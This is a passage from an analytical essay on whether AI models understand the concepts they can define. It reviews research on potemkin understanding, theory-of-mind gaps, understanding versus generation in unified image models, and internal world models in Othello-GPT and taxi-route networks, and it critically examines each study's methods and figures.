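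Suppose people interpret "haiku" in only three ways. Some correctly look for lines of five, seven and five syllables (ignoring, as the study does, the season and the two images). Some have misremembered the pattern as 5-8-5. Others accept any three lines with 17 syllables in total. The table shows how each would judge four poems, and adds a model with an interpretation that no person has:

| Interpretation | 5-7-5 poem | 5-8-5 poem | 6-5-6 poem | 2-7-5 poem |
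|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (f\*) | Yes | No | No | No |
| 5-8-5 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Any 17 syllables in three lines | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| The model's | Yes | No | No | Yes |

An examiner who asks only about the 5-7-5 poem can't tell people who have the correct interpretation, f\*, from those who only count to 17 syllables. If she also asks about the 6-5-6 poem, anyone who gets both right must have the correct interpretation. These two poems form a keystone, which is a minimal set of texts S such that any f in F_h that agrees with f\* on all of S is f\* itself.

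The model also answers both questions correctly, but it accepts the 2-7-5 poem. That poem is a potemkin, a term Mancoridis and colleagues took from Potemkin villages, elaborate façades with nothing behind them. The example is close to a real one, in which GPT-4o correctly defined a haiku as a 5-7-5 poem but then completed the first line "___ man" with "Old", giving it only two syllables.

The exam fails because the model's interpretation lies outside F_h. A keystone tests models as well as it tests people if models can have no interpretation that people lack. A potemkin shows that this assumption is false for a particular exam. A different exam could still work, since adding the 2-7-5 poem would catch this model. But to write a reliable exam for models, an examiner would have to know how models go wrong, and examiners have had far less time to learn this than teachers have had to learn how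 pupils go wrong.

### Thirty-two concepts

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 12 literary concepts, 9 from game theory (the mathematics of strategic choice) and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy, which means continuing with something only because of what one has already put into it. They used the definition as the keystone, on the assumption that a person who can clearly define a haiku understands haiku. They then looked at how well the models used the concepts they had defined correctly. The tasks for haiku, for instance, were:

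- classifying: say whether a given poem is a haiku;
- generating: write a haiku about friendship that uses the word "shield";
- editing: fill a gap in a poem so that it becomes a haiku.

Some of the poems came from competitions held after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised them. Economics doctoral students wrote the game theory examples. For the biases, psychologists judged 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.

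The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The potemkin rate measures how often they got a task wrong after defining the concept correctly:

| Task | Potemkin rate | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying | 0.55 | 72.5% |
| Generating | 0.40 | 60% |
| Editing | 0.40 | 60% |

The first row needs explaining. A model that guesses will classify half of the examples correctly, so the researchers doubled the error rate for this task to make guessing score 1. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that the models were wrong 27.5% of the time. The other two rates are ordinary error rates. (In the conference version, Mancoridis and colleagues print the overall classification rate as 0.44, but every model's own rate there is at least 0.47, so 0.55 must be the right figure.)

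Doubling makes it easy to see how far a model is from guessing, but a reader who skips the explanation will think the models misclassified more than half of the examples.

Failure rates also varied widely around the averages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed 23% of the generating tasks and Qwen2-VL failed 62%. In game theory, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 2.0 Flash failed every generating task for the concepts they had defined correctly. Some of these tasks were hard. One asked for a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, which are outcomes where no player can do better without another doing worse. It sometimes also required that no number appear twice. A person who understands Pareto optimality might well make a mistake on this task.

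The pattern was reversed for psychological biases, where Claude always wrote a suitable example but classified only about 69% of the Reddit posts correctly. The correct answer was the majority opinion of three psychologists. Whether a stranger's post shows a bias is often debatable, so some of Claude's errors may be reasonable disagreements.

### Would people do better?

The argument assumes that people who can define a concept don't make these mistakes, but the researchers did not give people the same tasks. Instead, they offer examples of errors that people would not typically make. In one, GPT-4o stated that two sides of a triangle must add up to more than the third, then proposed a triangle with sides of 7, 2 and 4. A few chosen examples like this do not show how often people would fail the other tasks.

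People can certainly define things they can't use. Pupils memorise definitions for exams, and someone who learnt English from books might define rhyme correctly but think "cough" rhymes with "though". If such people exist, a definition is not a keystone even for humans. GPT-4o's rhyme also has a human parallel in the boy R., who drew a bicycle and then saw that nobody could ride it.

Mancoridis and colleagues accept part of this objection. They say we might not trust a student who can state the quadratic formula until she has used it a few times. So they tried larger keystones, which required up to four correct classifications as well as the definition, and checked whether models that passed could answer ten more questions correctly. The larger keystones helped only modestly. But ten out of ten is a strict standard. A model or person who is right 90% of the time and makes independent mistakes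 would get all ten right only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time.

The framework also treats any wrong answer as a sign of a wrong interpretation, but someone who understands a concept can still make mistakes in applying it. Language models read tokens rather than sounds, so they may miscount syllables more often than people do without being confused about haiku. Miscounting can't easily explain "Old man", which is three syllables short. GPT-4o may have filled the gap with the most obvious word without counting at all. In that case it failed to apply its definition, but we can't infer much from its answer about whether it would have applied the definition if asked to check.

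The models were also not the strongest available, even in 2025. Only one of the seven, DeepSeek-R1, was a reasoning model, trained to write out its working before it answers. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how well the models of autumn 2026 would do.

### Models that reject their own examples

A person who always writes haiku in a 5-8-5 pattern misunderstands the form consistently, while a model might apply a concept differently from one occasion to the next. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models, including OpenAI's reasoning models o1-mini and o3-mini, for five examples and five non-examples of every concept. In a separate query, they showed each model its own text and asked whether it was an example. A model might, for instance, offer "time" and "mine" as a slant rhyme (a pair of words that nearly rhyme) and then deny that they are one.

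They call the share of such contradictions, again doubled, the incoherence score. It averaged 0.22, so the models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time. The differences between models were large:

| Model | Incoherence score | Contradicted itself |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 32% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.61 | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.13 | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.04 | 2% |
| o3-mini | 0.03 | 1.5% |

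In game theory, Claude contradicted itself 52% of the time, slightly more often than if it had judged its examples by tossing a coin.

This test avoids some of the benchmark's problems. When a model contradicts itself, either its example or its judgement must be wrong, whether or not the psychologists were right about a Reddit post. But a model's agreement with itself is weaker evidence than contradiction. Qwen2-VL made the most errors when classifying and generating, yet contradicted itself only 6.5% of the time, perhaps because it was often wrong in the same way twice.

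Incoherence also doesn't fit the formal framework well, because a model that accepts a slant rhyme when writing and rejects it when judging doesn't have a single interpretation f that could be right or wrong.

The researchers then automated the procedure to cover more subjects. They took questions from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects. When a model answered one correctly, it then wrote five related questions, answered them, and produced a subtly wrong version of each answer. The same model then marked the answers. Its marking differed from what the researchers expected about 31% of the time, which doubles to a rate of 0.62.

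Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on the true rate of potemkins, because a model that approves its own mistake goes uncounted. But some of the disagreements may have other causes. The instructions were to reject an answer if any of its reasoning was flawed, so a model could answer correctly, give flawed reasoning and then rightly reject its own answer. A model asked to make an answer wrong might also fail to do so. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which most often rejected their own examples, had two of the three lowest rates on this test, so the two procedures are very unlikely to measure the same weakness.

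### What a correct definition is worth

The central argument survives most of these objections. An exam is informative about people because few people who misunderstand the subject can pass it. We can't assume the same of a model trained on thousands of definitions, and the models tested here often misapplied concepts they had defined correctly. The argument requires only that a correct definition be weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a person, so it holds even if people sometimes make the same mistake.

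A rough calculation shows that a correct definition might tell us little about whether a model understands a concept. Suppose the models understood half of the concepts and defined all of those correctly. To define 94.2% of all the concepts correctly, they must also have correctly defined 88.4% of those they did not understand. A correct definition would then have a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ 0.884 ≈ 1.13 and would raise a 50% probability of understanding to about 53%. If they had understood 90% of the concepts, the ratio would be about 2.4, which is still weak evidence.

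The models may still have partly understood the concepts they misapplied. Even at classifying, they did clearly better than chance, and a model that recognises most slant rhymes has presumably learnt something about them.

### Mary and the mouldy crisps

A similar gap appears when models reason about people. Psychologists call the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend theory of mind. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, wrote short stories with the help of language models and kept 1,147 that human checkers approved. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the till. They asked models whether Mary is likely to know about the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and whether paying was reasonable. Guessing would be right half the time. Their results include models up to GPT-5:

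| Model | What Mary knows | What she will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

Several scores in the last column are far below 50%, so the models were not guessing. They may have judged Mary by what they knew themselves. They may also have taken "reasonable" to mean "a good idea", and buying mouldy crisps is not a good idea. The question about what Mary will do is not ambiguous in this way, so errors on it are more informative.

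The high scores in the first column are less impressive than they look. The main character is unaware of the problem in every story, so a model that always answered "no" would score 100%. A fairer test would include some stories in which Mary has looked inside the can.

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) reports the largest gap. The small model Llama-3.1-8B correctly identified what the character knew 99.4% of the time, but on the same stories it predicted the character's behaviour correctly 28.9% of the time and judged it correctly 26.2% of the time.

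The size of this gap depends partly on how researchers determine the model's answers. Saxena and colleagues calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer and took the more probable one, instead of having it write a reply. Gu and colleagues, who tested the same model on the same questions, found 88.1% for what the character knew, 38.5% for behaviour and 54.6% for judgement. The gap remained, but it was about 42 points instead of 72.

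The gap also does not appear on every set of stories. Saxena and colleagues tested three models on another set, which has questions about characters' attitudes and questions that take several steps of inference. The models scored between 8.5 points worse and 0.8 points better on the multi-step questions, which look harder. On a third set, Qwen-2.5-7B was better at working out how characters' mental states changed than at saying what those states were.

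### Whether more reasoning closes the gap

Telling a model to think step by step helps, but the model still makes many errors. Gu and colleagues found that this instruction raised GPT-4o's score for predicting behaviour from 49.5% to 62.8%, and its score for judging behaviour from 15.3% to 39.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 67.0% to 77.2% at predicting and from 24.9% to 39.4% at judging. The largest Llama model improved only at judging.

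GPT-4o's written reasoning on one story suggests why. Emily has hidden a venomous snake in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o wrote that the snake was dangerous, so the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. Its reasoning did not account for the neighbour being unable to see the snake.

Reminding the model of its own answer about what the character knew worked better for predicting behaviour. With that answer in the prompt, Claude predicted behaviour correctly 96.9% of the time and judged it correctly 84.1% of the time. GPT-4o reached 82.8% for behaviour but only 42.2% for judgement. Claude apparently had the information it needed but did not use it until the prompt repeated it.

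Llama-3.1-8B improved in the same uneven way in tests by Saxena and colleagues. A reminder raised its behaviour score from 28.9% to 63.2%, but its judgement score only to 34.0%. Showing it a solved question about behaviour from a similar story raised its behaviour score to 66.0% but lowered its judgement score to 14.0%, a difference that a single average would have hidden. Telling it to think step by step raised its behaviour score by less than four points, but this was a weak test of reasoning because the researchers seem to have compared the probabilities of the answers without letting the model write anything first.

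Models trained to reason do better in some respects. In the potemkin benchmark, DeepSeek-R1 classified about 91% of game theory examples correctly, compared with about 76% for DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek developed it. R1 also contradicted itself less. But it was no better at generating examples and worse at editing them, failing 52% of the editing tasks, compared with 36% for V3. In the stories about people, o1 answered 58.8% of the questions about behaviour correctly, and setting it to reason for longer raised this only to 60.2%.

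Studies from 2026 are similarly mixed. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) gave reasoning models altered versions of well-known puzzles about false beliefs. The models were completely wrong on only two of the alterations, which the paper suggests require the solver to picture the scene. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that reasoning models did consistently better on questions about beliefs and intentions, but not on questions about desires, where a model without reasoning tied for the top score of 0.689.

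Reasoning can even make a model worse at detecting an incorrect definition. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) altered definitions of technical terms and asked models whether they were correct. In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted an altered definition that at least one other model had rejected. Sometimes a model identified the flaw in a definition while reasoning but still accepted it. The study suggests that the model's confidence in a familiar definition outweighed the flaw it had identified.

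Not all of these errors show a lack of understanding. One altered definition described a spare component that takes over after a failure, but left out that the main component has to be the one that fails. An engineer might fill in that detail without noticing it was missing.

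## Image models that both make pictures and describe them

West and colleagues used one model to make pictures and others to interpret them, so their image results could not show whether any single system understood what it drew. A unified multimodal model both makes and interprets pictures, so researchers can ask it for a picture of a carnation, then ask it which flower a photograph shows. They can also train one copy of a network to answer questions about images, a second to generate images and a third to do both, and see whether learning one ability improves the other. Researchers cannot run this training experiment on people, who nearly all recognise ducks long before they can draw them.

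The two abilities may still be fairly separate inside one model. BAGEL, an open model that appears in most of the studies below, has two encoders, which turn pictures into numbers. To answer questions, it uses an encoder from a network that learned to match pictures with captions. To generate pictures, it uses one that learned to compress pictures and rebuild them. Much of the rest of BAGEL also comes in two copies, which exchange information at every layer. Other unified models attach an image generator to a language model.

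### From noise to a picture

Most of these models generate images by diffusion or a close relative of it. During training, the computer takes a captioned picture and mixes it with random noise:

noisy picture = a × picture + b × noise, where a² + b² = 1

The network receives the noisy picture, the caption and the noise level, and estimates the noise. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between its estimate and the noise the computer added.

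To make a new picture of a duck, the system starts with random noise. The network estimates the noise as if it covered a picture of a duck, and the system removes a little of it. The system repeats this, often a few dozen times. The duck's outline usually forms in the early steps, with details such as feathers settling late in the process.

### Turning a generator into a classifier

A network that only learned to generate pictures can also classify them, because the caption changes its estimate of the noise. Suppose a photograph shows either a duck or a goose. A program adds noise to it and has the network estimate that noise twice, once with the caption "a photo of a duck" and once with "a photo of a goose". The correct caption should usually give the smaller error, because it steers the network toward features that are really in the photograph. The program repeats this with many samples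 of noise, averages the errors for each caption and chooses the caption with the lower average.

The justification is Bayes' rule:

P(duck | picture) = P(picture | duck) × P(duck) ÷ P(picture)

P(picture) is the same whichever label is correct. If ducks and geese are equally common, the better label is therefore the one that makes the picture more probable. A diffusion model does not give this probability directly, but its errors, suitably weighted and added up, give an approximate value for the logarithm:

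P(picture | duck) ÷ P(picture | goose) ≈ e^(error with "goose" − error with "duck")

The difference between two labels' weighted errors is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, with the picture as the evidence. If the errors are 102 for "goose" and 100 for "duck", the ratio is e² ≈ 7.4 in favor of "duck", which raises the probability of a duck from 50% to about 88%.

In 2023 Alexander Li and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tested whether the image generator Stable Diffusion 2 could classify photographs. It sorted them into 1,000 categories with about 61% accuracy, although nobody had trained it to do so. An early version of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, reached about 58%, and a much larger successor reached about 77%. Classifying with Stable Diffusion was very slow because the network had to run many times for each label. Also in 2023, Kevin Clark and Priyank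 Jaini at Google found that the generator Imagen could match colours to the right objects in simple scenes where CLIP could not.

These results show that learning to make pictures can give a network much of the information it needs to recognise them. But the researchers' program, rather than the generator, supplies the possible labels, compares the errors and chooses a label. Stable Diffusion 2 also processes captions with a component taken from a CLIP-like model, so some of its success may come from that component's training in matching pictures with captions. Imagen is the better example because the component that processes its captions was trained only on text.

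### The same question answered in words and in a picture

*Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced GapEval, a set of 646 questions for which a unified model can produce its own answer as either text or an image. For example, a model might be given a picture of a man and have to either say who he is or generate another picture of him. GPT-5-mini marked the answers, and its marks matched those of human markers on 92% of a sample of 200.

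The table shows some results for questions about world knowledge. The last column is a calculation of how often a model would get both answers right if success in one form had nothing to do with success in the other:

| Model | Right in words | Right in a picture | Right in both | Both, if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 88.2% | 58.5% | 52.2% | 51.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 94.6% | 62.6% | 59.2% | 59.2% |
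| Show-o2 | 86.3% | 55.8% | 49.3% | 48.2% |
| OmniGen2 | 86.2% | 35.5% | 29.9% | 30.6% |

The last two columns are almost the same. BAGEL drew a correct picture for about 59% of the questions it could answer in words, and for about 53% of those it could not. A correct answer in words was therefore very weak evidence that BAGEL would draw the picture correctly.

A model may know the answer and still draw the wrong picture. Plenty of people know that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude* but couldn't draw a likeness of him. Pictures were also sometimes easier for a model than words. On questions about changing a picture according to instructions, BAGEL made the change correctly 76% of the time and described the result correctly 59% of the time. The gap between the two was widest in reasoning, where it got 36% right in words and 5% in pictures.

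Wang and colleagues also combine the results into a gap score from 0 to 100, meant to adjust for the difficulty of the questions. This score can mislead. On questions about numbers of objects, EMU3.5 was right 3% of the time in words and never in pictures, yet its gap score was 93. The percentages are easier to interpret, but at least one of them must be wrong, because UniPic2 reportedly got more reasoning questions right in both words and pictures than it got right in pictures.

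Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Unified Generation and Understanding Models Maintain Semantic Equivalence*, tried to avoid the problem of likenesses. They took 2,164 questions from text-only tests and asked models to reply in text or to generate an image with the answer written on it, in white on black. As a control, they gave the models the answer and asked only for an image of it. Another model scored each reply for legibility, completeness and correctness. These are the scores for correctness, out of 100:

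| Model | Answer in text | Answer written in an image | Given text written in an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 77.0 | 0.2 | 11.3 |
| UniLIP | 84.1 | 0.3 | 4.0 |
| BLIP3o | 83.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Emu3 | 46.4 | 0.4 | 2.8 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models can render text but lose the meaning when they have to answer in an image. The last column contradicts this. BLIP3o could hardly ever copy out an answer it had been given, so its failure to write down an answer it had worked out shows little about whether it had lost the meaning.

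Jiang and colleagues also argue that poor rendering can't be the cause, because scores for answering in images and for copying text were almost uncorrelated within most models. But nearly all the scores for completeness and correctness are close to zero, which leaves little variation to correlate. The scores of the image generator Qwen-Image are more informative. It scored 48 for writing given text correctly and 6.5 for writing the correct answer to a question, so it evidently had trouble with more than lettering. However, they did not test whether it could answer the same questions in text.

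### Whether knowledge reaches the generator

Arithmetic with small numbers more cleanly separates knowing the answer from being able to draw it. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (Niu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of tests called UniSandbox. In one test, the model has to draw as many erasers as the result of 3 − 2. Every result is below seven, which reduces the effect of the models' trouble with large numbers of objects. Other prompts give arbitrary rules, such as that "A" stands for 1 and 1 stands for a cat, and the model has to draw the animal that "A" represents. These prompts come in pairs with different correct answers, and a model has to get both right.

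On the simplest sums, BAGEL produced the right picture 7% of the time. On the rules it scored zero, while a model that picked one of the two possible objects at random would pass a quarter of the pairs. But when BAGEL reasoned in text before generating the picture, it scored 60% on the simplest sums and 75% on the simplest rules. Its average across all the tasks rose from 3% to 51%.

BAGEL could therefore work out many of the answers and draw them, but it rarely did so without first writing out its reasoning. It could partly learn to do without the writing. Niu and colleagues trained BAGEL on its own successful pictures, with the reasoning removed, and its score on the simplest sums without written reasoning rose from 7% to 29%. Training on the hardest rules alone did not work, because the model ended up drawing the same object every time. Starting with easy rules and moving on to harder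 ones raised its score on the hardest from zero to 27%.

The researchers then taught the language side of each model facts about invented people. One, Kaelorix, is a blond boy who likes strawberries and sunflowers. They checked in text that the model had learned these facts, then asked for a picture of Kaelorix's favourite fruit. BAGEL succeeded on 10% of such requests without written reasoning and 63% with it. When the request described the person's attributes and asked for a portrait, the scores were 0% and 15%. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only about 50 requests in all, so the scores are rough, but the rise from 10% to 63% is too large to dismiss.

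Wang and colleagues found a similar separation when they changed what models had already learned. They trained models to call a microwave oven a rice cooker, or to draw one when asked for the other. Training on either answers or pictures greatly improved that kind of output but left the other nearly unchanged. They infer that answering and drawing rely on separate knowledge.

Another explanation is that the model learned only a new way of using words. Someone who agrees to call microwaves "rice cookers" has not changed his mind about what either looks like. The facts about Kaelorix are better evidence because they give the model new information to use without contradicting what it already knows. BAGEL's success after reasoning in text also suggests that the difficulty there was accessing the knowledge, since the generating side did not need its own copy.

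### Training one ability with and without the other

If making something helps people understand it, learning to generate images might help a model interpret them. In *UniG2U-Bench*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2026) cite Feynman's line about creating and understanding as a guide for choosing tasks. They collected 3,000 questions that a sketch should help answer, including geometry problems, mazes and jigsaws. They compared unified models, which both generate and interpret images, with their base models, the ordinary vision-language models that developers built them from.

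The unified models generally did worse than their base models, even when they answered directly. Drawing a picture first usually lowered their scores further, though it often helped in tasks involving space, visual illusions or several rounds of reasoning.

Wen and colleagues attribute the general decline to interference between the two abilities. They reject forgetting as the explanation because developers had continued to train the models on questions about images. This reason is not conclusive, since a model can forget a skill despite some practice. Some unified models also had no true base model, so the researchers compared them with the closest one available. The comparison shows a decline under current methods of building unified models, but not that learning to generate images causes it.

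A sketch can fail to help because it is wrong or because the model cannot use it. *When Does Visual Generation Help Visual Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models?* (Zhu, Kan and colleagues, 2026) tests which is the case by giving models correct visual aids for six kinds of puzzle. With a coordinate grid laid over the maze, the vision-language model Qwen3.5-9B solved 90% of the easy mazes, compared with 25% when it reasoned in text alone. But most open unified models still solved almost none of the puzzles with aids of this kind, so poor drawing was evidently not their main problem.

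The most direct comparison comes from September 2026. Wu, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models*, started with a small language model that had never seen a picture. They trained versions of it to interpret images, to generate them, or to do both, and repeated this with two designs. In the shared design, text and images go through the same parameters. In the split design, text has one set of parameters and all images have another. Each cell below gives the score after training for one ability alone, then the score after training for both:

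| Design | Questions about text in images | Questions about visual detail and space | Pictures that match the prompt | Predicted human preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 72.0 → 72.1 | 60.7 → 61.8 | 51.2 → 51.0 | 7.05 → 5.92 |
| Split | 66.8 → 62.1 | 59.5 → 57.5 | 57.6 → 63.5 | 7.72 → 7.97 |

Learning both abilities slightly improved the answers and made the pictures worse in the shared design, whereas in the split design it improved the pictures and made the answers worse. Whether generation helps interpretation therefore depends on how the network is arranged, so a result from one model may not apply to others.

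Wu and colleagues then tried a third design, in which the model uses the same parameters for text and for images it has to interpret, and separate parameters for images it is generating. This design came close to or exceeded the best score in every column of the table. But they report no versions of it trained for only one ability, and they also added training in restoring partly hidden pictures. The results therefore show that the two abilities can coexist without much loss, but not that each improved the other.

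The third design did show gains in both directions on tasks that share a lot of knowledge. One pair of tasks used SVG, the code that language models write when they draw. The model had to write the code for an icon it was shown, or generate the picture that a piece of code describes. Training on both tasks raised the score for writing code from 80.6 to 81.7 and the score for generating pictures from 80.2 to 86.5. The model also got better at answering questions about how a drawing would look from its code alone.

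In the other pair, the model answered questions about three-dimensional scenes and generated views of them, such as the missing middle frame of a short sequence. Training on both improved its answers on eight of nine tests and raised the average from 57.2 to 59.0. It also made the generated views more accurate.

A model trained on both tasks has also seen more material, which might help even if generating as such does not. Wu and colleagues tested this with geometry. They gave one model extra diagrams to draw or edit, and another the same diagrams to describe in words:

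| Test | No extra diagrams | Describing the diagrams | Drawing the diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry3K | 59.9 | 63.6 | 65.4 |
| PGPS9K | 72.4 | 73.9 | 73.4 |
| MathVerse | 60.1 | 59.1 | 63.2 |
| MathVista | 71.8 | 73.6 | 74.3 |

Drawing helped more than describing on three of the four tests, but on Geometry3K about two-thirds of the gain also appeared when the model only described the diagrams. This is modest evidence that a model can learn some things about geometry better by drawing than by describing.

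### Details that the answers miss

A model's two encoders may also keep different information about the same picture. In *What Generation Knows* (October 2026), Ru, Lian and colleagues compared the two encoders in six unified models. They used 2,084 pairs of pictures that differ in one small respect: an object, an attribute such as colour, the number of things, or how things are arranged. For each pair they also made a control picture by changing the pixels in the same place by the same amount, for instance by altering the brightness, without changing what the picture depicts.

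A response counted as strong if the real change affected an encoder's output more than twice as much as the control did. On average, the generation side alone responded strongly in 28.18% of samples, and the understanding side alone in 2.48%. The gap between them varied widely. The figures were 57% and 0.3% for changes of attribute in the model Lance, but 9% and 7% for changes of number in BAGEL.

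This difference is to be expected, because an encoder that helps rebuild a picture has to keep small details, while one that matches pictures with captions can discard whatever captions seldom mention. The difference doesn't show that the generation side knows what the details mean, because the measurements come from the encoders or the layers just after them, before most of the network has processed the picture. A photograph of a five-legged dog also preserves the fifth leg without any knowledge of dogs.

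Still, the information is available to the model. Ru and colleagues added a component that passes it to the part of the model that answers questions, and trained three models to use it. All three did better on all five tests than versions trained on the same questions without the component. BAGEL's score on VStar-Bench, which asks about small details in large pictures, rose from 39.3 to 47.1. Some of the improvement may come from the component's extra capacity and its training on a million more images.

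A wrong answer is therefore weaker evidence of ignorance than it seems, as when C.K. failed to name drawings of objects he knew well. But the evidence for hidden knowledge depends on how researchers bring it out. Ru and colleagues had to train the models further, which may have taught them to interpret the details. BAGEL drew Kaelorix's strawberries without further training once it wrote down the relevant information first, which is much better evidence that it already had the knowledge when it drew the wrong fruit.

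## Models trained only on game moves or taxi routes

Large language and image models train on so much material that nobody can list everything they might have copied. A small model trained on one kind of sequence is easier to study because researchers know exactly what its training data contained. If it continues the sequences correctly, they can look inside it for a representation of what the sequences describe, often called a world model. *MetaOthello* (2026) uses the working definition of an internal representation from which one could reconstruct the state of whatever produced the sequence. For a list of moves in a board game, that state is the position of the pieces.

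A system can produce correct sequences without such a representation. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give the example of a game in which two players take turns dropping discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until it is full. A program that picks columns at random keeps no record of the grid, but its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full. Legal moves are therefore more informative when their legality depends on more of the earlier moves.

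### Othello moves without a board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc may change colour several times in a game, so it is hard to tell which moves are legal without keeping track of the whole board.

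Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT, a small network of the same type as GPT language models, on lists of Othello moves. Each move named a square, such as F4, and reached the network as one of 60 arbitrary symbols, one for each square except the central four, which are occupied from the start. The training data did not indicate that there was a board, that some squares were next to each other, or that discs had colours. One version trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and another on about 112,000 championship games.

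Before training, the network's top suggestion was illegal 93% of the time. Training on random games reduced this to 0.01% in games the network had not seen, and training on championship games reduced it to 5.17%. To check whether the network had memorised games, the researchers removed every game that began with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and trained a new copy. Its suggestions in games that began with C5 were illegal only 0.02% of the time. Othello-GPT therefore can't work like Block's table of conversations, though it could still rely on shorter patterns.

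### Reading the board and changing it

As Othello-GPT processes a list of moves, each of its layers produces 512 numbers for each move. Li and colleagues trained probes to predict from these numbers whether each square was empty, black or white. A linear probe, which only multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results, misclassified more than 20% of squares. A more powerful, nonlinear probe misclassified 1.7% at best. The same kind of probe misclassified about 25% when it was trained on numbers from an untrained network.

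This suggests that the network represents the board, but there are two other explanations. The powerful probe might have worked out part of the board itself from traces of the moves. Or the information might be present in the network without affecting the moves it suggests.

The researchers tested this by editing the board inside the network. They gave it part of a game, changed its internal numbers until the probe's output showed one disc in the other colour, and let it finish calculating. If the edited board had ten legal moves, for example, they took the network's top ten suggestions and counted the illegal moves included and the legal ones missed. The network averaged 0.12 such mistakes per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits also worked for boards that can't occur in any legal game, with 0.06 mistakes compared with 2.59. The network can't have memorised what follows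 such a position, because no game in its training contained one.

Kenneth Li has compared a network trained on Othello moves to a crow that listens through a window to two people calling out their moves and starts calling out legal moves of its own. If someone finds seeds on the windowsill laid out like the discs, the crow may be using them to keep track of the game. If moving one seed changes the crow's next call to suit the new layout, the crow is almost certainly using them. Similarly, editing the network's representation of the board gives stronger evidence than detecting it with a probe, because moves that matched the altered board would be very unlikely if the network did not use that representation.

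Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network encodes the board more simply than it had seemed, representing discs as "mine" or "yours", depending on whose turn it is, rather than as black or white. A black disc is "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next, and a linear probe for colour can't follow that switch because its weights are fixed. When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to report "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead, accuracy rose from about 75% to as much as 99.6%. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) repeated the measurement and got similar figures.

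They could then edit a disc just by adding a fixed set of numbers:

new activity = old activity + α × direction for "mine"

Here α sets the strength of the edit. The edit produced 0.10 mistakes per position, about as few as the more complicated method. The result also makes it much less likely that the probe was computing the information itself rather than reading it from the model, because a linear probe can compute very little.

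But the network does not always use the whole board. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. When few squares are left, most of them may be legal, so a shortcut may be enough. Edits to the board still changed the network's suggestions late in the game, so it probably uses both methods. In 2024 another group examined how the network works out the board and found many separate rules, each for a small part of it. Their best guess was that the network has no single compact method, but they could not rule one out. I don't think this makes the board any less real, since a person can also keep track of a game with a collection of small rules. It does make the network more likely to fail in situations its rules do not cover.

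*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports similar board features in seven language models trained on Othello, so the finding is not limited to one network.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues trained similar networks on routes between the pickup and drop-off points of New York taxi rides. Each training sequence listed the start, the destination and directions such as north or east. The training data did not include the map, which had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network trained on the shortest routes, one on routes that were shortest under simulated traffic, and one on routes that wandered randomly between two points.

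Given new pairs of points, the networks produced valid routes between them 96% to 99% of the time. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time. Anyone testing it as a navigation tool might well have concluded that it had learned the map.

The researchers then tested whether the networks treated routes that end in the same place alike. If two taxis reach the same corner by different routes and have the same destination, the same turns are legal for both from then on. The researchers had a network generate 30 continuations of the first route, and the network failed if it gave any turn in them a probability below 1% after the second route. A second test measured how often a network correctly distinguished routes that end in different places, by allowing a continuation after only one of them.

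| Training routes | Next turn legal | Location read by a probe | Same place treated alike | Different places distinguished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | nearly 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest in traffic | nearly 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random | nearly 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

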